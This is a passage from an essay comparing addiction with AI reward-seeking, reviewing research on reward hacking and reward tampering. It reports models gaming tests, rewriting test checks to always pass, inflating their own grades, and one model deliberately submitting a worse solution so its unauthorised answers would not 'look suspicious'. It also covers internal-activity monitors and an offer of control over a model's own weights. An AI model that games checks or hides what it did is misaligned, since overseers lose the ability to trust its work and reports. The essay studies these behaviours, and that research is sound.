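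Neither drawback resembles what heroin does to a person. An agent that no longer learns from reward keeps the skills it already has, and one that wanted to protect its reward from interference would have good reason to use them. Heavy drug use makes it harder for a person to hold a job, keep up a deception or plan far ahead, but pressing a button need not reduce an AI's ability to do these things.

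## What trained AI models show about reward-seeking

Heavy heroin use doesn't show whether a person wants the drug or the reward it brings, and cheating raises the same question about AI models. Developers train language models by reinforcement on coding tasks, and an automated grader scores each attempt, often by running tests. Some models learn to pass the tests without solving the problem, for instance by writing a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Such a model may be trying to get a high score, or it may be repeating behavior that earned a high score before, much as the litter robot picks up litter.

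To tell whether a model cheats out of habit or to get reward, an experimenter has to change what earns reward and see what the model does before further training can correct it. Outcome devaluation, the test for habit in rats, uses the same logic. A model that cheats only out of habit should keep cheating in the same way, while one that pursues reward should switch to whatever it now believes will earn it.

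| Change to the situation | Model that repeats reinforced cheating | Model that pursues reward | Model that does what its users want |
|---|---|---|---|
| It learns that the tests no longer count | Keeps gaming the tests | Looks for whatever counts now | Solves the problem, as before |
| It learns that the grader and its users want opposite things | Does what it did before | Follows the grader | Follows the users |
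| It can set its own score without doing the task | Does the task in its usual way, cheating included | Sets the score | Does the task |

Since 2025, several groups have run experiments of roughly this kind. They bear on the fifth premise of the objection from addiction, that artificial agents resemble people.

### What would count against Turner

People use the term "reward hacking" for different kinds of cheating. *Confusion around the Term Reward Hacking* separates exploiting a flawed reward during training from cheating on a task set out in the prompt, which a model can also do outside training. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking"*, Turner distinguishes reward optimization from specification gaming. In reward optimization, an AI tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting its reward function. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to produce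 a high-scoring answer. He thinks almost all the reward hacking seen in language models is specification gaming, which his 2022 claim was not about.

Some cases are hard to classify as either specification gaming or reward tampering. A reader of the essay mentioned an AI that was supposed to make a function run faster but instead overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. Another reader saw the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, rather than part of it, which would make this specification gaming. But Everitt and colleagues count feeding false information to a reward function as tampering, so they would presumably call this tampering.

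Turner has said what would prove him wrong. A published result would have to show that a system trained by reinforcement, given a clear choice, chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward more than 70 per cent of the time, across varied tasks. The system would have to interfere with the reward signal itself, and the behaviour would have to come from ordinary training, without instructions or demonstrations that taught the system to maximize reward. Turner predicts that this will not happen.

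He makes a second prediction for a stricter case, in which researchers also rule out that the system is acting out what it has read about AI. He suspects that models learn the stereotype that smart AIs always want reward, and may act accordingly once they see themselves as smart AIs. For similar reasons, he doesn't trust a model's written reasoning as evidence of its motives. A model that writes it should do something "to get higher reward" may be using the word loosely, repeating a phrase, seeking reward as a means to something else, or valuing it for its own sake.

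### Honest answers that taught a model to cheat

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could learn to cheat without being rewarded for it. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems that each had one wrong test case, so a program could pass every test only if it included a special exception for the wrong one. The model cheated 28 per cent of the time when they urged it to pass the tests even if it had to add such exceptions, and warned that it would otherwise get no reward.

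The researchers then had the model try each problem ten times, kept only honest attempts, and checked them by hand, which left 146 examples. Before training the model on these examples, they deleted the instruction to pass the tests, so that the honest answers appeared to follow a neutral request. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated significantly more often than the original. Another copy, trained on honest answers with the instruction left in, cheated less than the original.

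The model's reasoning before each answer suggests why. In half of the examples the model mentioned the tests, in 32 per cent it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20 per cent it noted that one was wrong. The training strengthened this reasoning along with the honest answers. Azarbal and colleagues trained the model to reproduce selected answers instead of using a reward, but REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for honest answers and 0 for the rest would do much the same.

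Turner, who mentored the project and had suggested that perfect labels might still go wrong, counts the result as a success for his view of reward. No cheating answer was ever reinforced, so the model can't have learned from this training that cheating leads to reward. The content of its reasoning when it gave a good answer evidently mattered, as he supposed in the case of the kidnapped person who thinks about saving a puppy. But the result is also awkward for his view, because the model was reasoning about passing tests, under a threat of losing reward, and such reasoning became more common. That resembles the route to wireheading in his pizza example.

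One reader separated two claims that the experiment might support. The first is that training on a line of written reasoning makes a model write more such reasoning, which is hardly in doubt. It is less certain that training also strengthens whatever hidden computation produced an answer, because a different computation might be the easiest way to make that answer more likely. Training on the answers alone would help separate the two claims, and Azarbal agreed that this would be worth doing.

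The effect also depends on how often a model cheats before training. Two later models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, cheated often at first, and the same training made them cheat less, though still more than copies trained with the instruction left in. Azarbal and colleagues don't think their mechanism explains why leading models cheat today.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Turner wrote in his 2025 essay that nobody knew how to test reliably why an AI had acted as it did. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, has since proposed a way. The researchers trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides, that describe what a grader rewards. The documents never describe an AI acting on this information, since the model might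 then just imitate it. The researchers avoided stating the grader's preferences in the prompt because a capable model may take such a statement for a test, as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did in one of their examples, where it sided with the user.

The first version of the experiment trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European Union law favoured a certain coding style. The model inferred that the leadership must want to follow EU law, and adopted the style. This version failed because any change in behaviour could mean that the model had drawn conclusions about somebody else's wishes.

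So they set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader favours a behaviour and that another authority, such as the users, opposes it. A second copy learns the reverse. The measure is

gap = rate of the behaviour when the grader favours it and the other authority opposes it − rate when the grader opposes it and the other authority favours it

A model with a fixed habit would do the same thing in both cases, so its gap would be zero. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. In a check on short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority for each of three models that had been deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership.

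They then applied it to copies of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training and were saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. In one task, the model has promised a supervisor to be honest and can finish the job only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise when OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Copy of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
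|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy already broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it had read any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task didn't make it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty did make it almost entirely honest. In the early copy, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting point. Højmark and colleagues suspect the documents drew attention to honesty in general.

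The pattern also appeared in choices with no moral stakes. The researchers tested three choices of coding style, including single or double quotation marks, and averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks. They measured these gaps in log-odds, a scale on which a rise from 98 to 99 per cent counts about as much as one from 50 to 67, because each roughly doubles the odds. As training went on, o3 increasingly sided with the grader. When the documents set users, leadership and EU law against each other, the gaps changed comparatively little. Training had therefore made o3 more responsive to the grader in particular, not just to anything it read.

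Another result is even harder to explain by habit. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points in the ordinary model and 86 in the cheating one. A habit of cheating on tests should not affect whether a model follows its grader's punctuation preferences.

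These findings favour the view that reinforcement can lead a learner to pursue something close to reward. Under the habit theory of addiction, repetition should make behaviour depend less on its result, but more training made o3's behaviour depend more on what it believed would be rewarded. The late copy looks more like Hogarth's smokers, who chose tobacco less as soon as they read health warnings.

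This doesn't show that o3 was a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. Breaking the promise finished the task, and a program works equally well with either kind of quotation mark, so the model didn't have to give up the task for the reward in either case. The researchers show a transcript in which the user asks for an odd number, a visible note indicates that the grader rewards even ones, and the model ignores the user, but they chose this example for effect. On evaluations designed to expose reward-seeking, the two copies of o3 acted for the grader's benefit in 39 to 42 per cent of attempts, well short of the 70 per cent in Turner's prediction. Acting for the grader also differs from interfering with the reward signal.

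The method also can't distinguish between a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that values it as a means, for example to avoid being changed. The models had to be thinking about code, where training pressure is strongest, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

A few months earlier, a reader of Turner's essay had suggested an intermediate description, in which o3 wants to "solve the task" in a sense closer to what gets rewarded than to what people intend. Solving the task in this sense includes tampering with tests. The reader doubted that o3 would short-circuit its own reward if it could. The Apollo and OpenAI results fit this description well. They suggest that o3 is like the heroin user who wants a feeling that usually comes with the signal and may not care about the signal itself.

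### What developers report about their own models

Højmark and colleagues also collect what AI companies have published about models that think about their graders. Early in training, versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and shaped their answers accordingly. Anthropic's report on another model, Claude Mythos, describes a case in which the model obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model that only wanted the highest score would have submitted the perfect solution. This model seems to have considered that a person might look at the result, which fits a concern with being caught at least as well as a desire for reward.

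Models do not put all of this thinking in their written reasoning. Anthropic used a monitor that reads the model's internal activity and found signs that Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, internal activity differed between environments that were easier and harder to cheat in, and this difference grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

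Of these reports, the experiment on Fable 5 is the most informative because it shows cause and effect. Part of the model's reward came from representing its grader, so reinforcement would tend to strengthen that representation. This answers one of Turner's replies to Christiano, that an agent in a maze doesn't need to represent the machinery that produces its reward. But the experiment doesn't show what the model would do if pleasing the grader meant abandoning the task.

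Other reports are more ambiguous. METR, which evaluates AI models, detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested, but the rate doesn't show why the model cheated. *CheatBench* (2026) reports that Anthropic undid part of a training run after agents had learned to address reviewers their instructions never mentioned, and to load their answers with disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty. The disclaimers could be a habit that the reward had strengthened. Addressing an unmentioned reviewer suggests that the agents had some idea of who was scoring their work, but it could also have become a habit after happening to please a reviewer once. Real incidents in which agents have used information they had no permission to see or attacked outside systems are no easier to interpret.

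### Models that control their own reward

In 2024, Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks, each easier to game than the last. The models later rewrote their own reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner takes this result as support for his view that reward is not the optimization target.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, made tampering much easier by letting models grade themselves. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do simple arithmetic and summarize news articles. Training ran for 500 rounds and used REINFORCE with a running average subtracted from the reward. In one condition, the reward was an outside score. In another, the model also graded its own work, but the outside score was still the reward. In the key condition, the model's own grade was its reward.

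Rewards ran from 0 to 1, and a model could always award itself 1, so a model that maximizes reward should do so every time. If honest work earns 0.2, awarding itself 1 earns the model 0.8 more on every attempt, however far ahead it plans. Africa and Ting prove the general result for any agent that can choose its reward directly.

The models largely behaved as the mathematics predicted. When Llama's reward for a summary was its own grade, the reward rose to about 0.95, while the quality of the summaries, which the researchers measured by overlap with reference summaries, was about 0.05. When the reward was an outside score, reward and quality were both about 0.20. Llama also overrated its summaries by about 0.55 when its grades had no effect on reward, so some of the inflation was overconfidence. The inflation was much smaller, about 0.20, for film reviews, where answers are clearly right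 or wrong.

Llama earned a lot of reward while doing almost none of its task, so it looks like a reward optimizer as Turner defined one in *Reward is not the optimization target*. But Llama never had to choose between reward and a good summary, because a good summary with a grade of 1 would have earned exactly as much as a bad one. Since the quality of the summaries didn't affect the reward, training did nothing to maintain it. Mistral also inflated its grades, but it still got about 75 per cent of the arithmetic right.

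A habit of writing high grades would explain all of this, since high grades earned reward. To test whether the models were seeking reward, someone would have to tell a trained model that its grades no longer count, or that low grades now earn more reward, and see whether its grades change.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) has the same limitation. In its experiments, a model undergoing reinforcement learning can edit the program that tests its code, and it learns to replace the checks with lines that always pass. This is reward tampering in the strict sense, but it is also the behavior that earned reward during training. The paper says its setup is meant for studying cheating and does not represent how companies usually configure such systems, since withholding permission to edit the tests would be simpler. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose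 AI* (2026), which reviews research on gaming and tampering, finds that models can clearly do both and regards how readily they would do so under natural conditions as the main open question.

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) offers a more direct comparison with addiction because it applies the clinical signs of pathological gambling to models' betting. Models took more risks when they could choose the size of their bets and when the researchers asked them to set their own profit goal. In two models, the researchers added a pattern of internal activity taken from the model's own betting. This changed how much the model wagered, more clearly in one model than in the other.

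Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" only to describe behaviour. The researchers varied the rules of the game, not the models' training, so winning money didn't strengthen anything in the models' weights and was not reward in Turner's sense. The models may have been imitating the many descriptions of gamblers in their training text. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether reinforcement produces a desire for reward. It does show that a model can resemble an addicted person without having acquired the behaviour in the same way, so the comparison should be made carefully.

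### Why more training might favour reward-seeking

If o3 did attend more to its grader as training went on, the reason may be that doing so helps it earn reward on almost every task. Turner considered this possibility in 2022, and *Physics of RL* (2026) models it mathematically. In the model, an AI attempts each task either with or without reasoning about what will earn reward. Both approaches can eventually reach a perfect score. Training strengthens whichever earns more reward, and the AI gets better at each approach in proportion to how often it uses it. Gains on one task partly carry over to similar tasks.

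Variety matters because of this carry-over. If a tenth of any strengthening carries over from each task to every other, then with a hundred tasks, reasoning about reward gets 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 times the strengthening it would get from one task, while a trick that works on only one task gets no such boost. If reasoning about reward also gives an initial advantage and carries over at least as well as direct skill, it becomes dominant given enough variety, even if the model hardly ever did it at first. The rarer it was at the start, the more variety this takes, and the boundary is nearly a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales.

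No experiment has yet tested this. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including that getting better at a task directly doesn't help attempts that involve reasoning about reward. A reader objected that such reasoning has a downside, and that if it always depends on skill at the task itself, training might simply improve the skill. o3's attention to the grader grew with more training, which loosely fits the hypothesis, but Højmark and colleagues didn't vary the range of tasks, which is what the post's model is about. *Physics of RL* proposes building small language models in which researchers could measure the advantage and the carry-over directly.

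*Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, uses another simple model to illustrate how the strategies a model tries first can determine which one it ends up with, because strategies that succeed early are reinforced and then tried more often. This fits better with Turner's expectation that agents will settle on their tasks before they learn to want reward. It also suggests that what a language model learns before reinforcement learning could matter as much as the reward.

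### Motives that look alike in training

Another difficulty is that quite different motives can produce the same behaviour throughout training. *Clarifying the Role of the Behavioral Selection Model* explains a theory about which motives would cause their own survival. One candidate is a motive to earn reward, or something close to it. Another is a long-term aim that the model can pursue only if it gets through training, so it earns reward for that purpose. The third is a jumble of narrow motives, such as flattering users and writing in the expected answers to tests, that together happen to score well. Turner's shards would be an example of the third.

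Models with any of these motives would cheat wherever cheating earned reward, so observing the cheating doesn't reveal which motives a model has. Their behavior should differ after training. A capable model that wants reward will look for new ways to get it as they become available, whereas a model with a jumble of narrow motives is unlikely to pursue a strategy that resembles nothing in its training. The post adds that the theory leaves out the effect of a model's own reflection on its motives, which might matter more than training.

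*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), by the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that reward is only one of several closely related goals a model might have. A model might instead aim only for its present action to be reinforced, or aim to be the version that its developers go on to use. These goals would be hard to tell apart from reward-seeking, for much the same reason that it is hard to tell whether a heroin user wants the drug, the feeling or the signal.

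Redwood describes a test that is very similar to Turner's choice. The developers truthfully offer a model full control of its weights and training process, inside an isolated container, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. They are open that they might not use a model that does this. A model that cares only about its present reward should accept, since it doesn't care what happens afterwards.

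Redwood proposes this test but gives no results, and it expects difficulties. The model may not believe the offer, and may suspect that the developers will interrupt it and train it to behave differently. Training a model to pass such tests might teach it to distrust them. A refusal would also be hard to interpret. Turner's explanation of why people don't wirehead predicts that a model that cares about its task would refuse, but a model that wanted above all to stay in use would refuse too.
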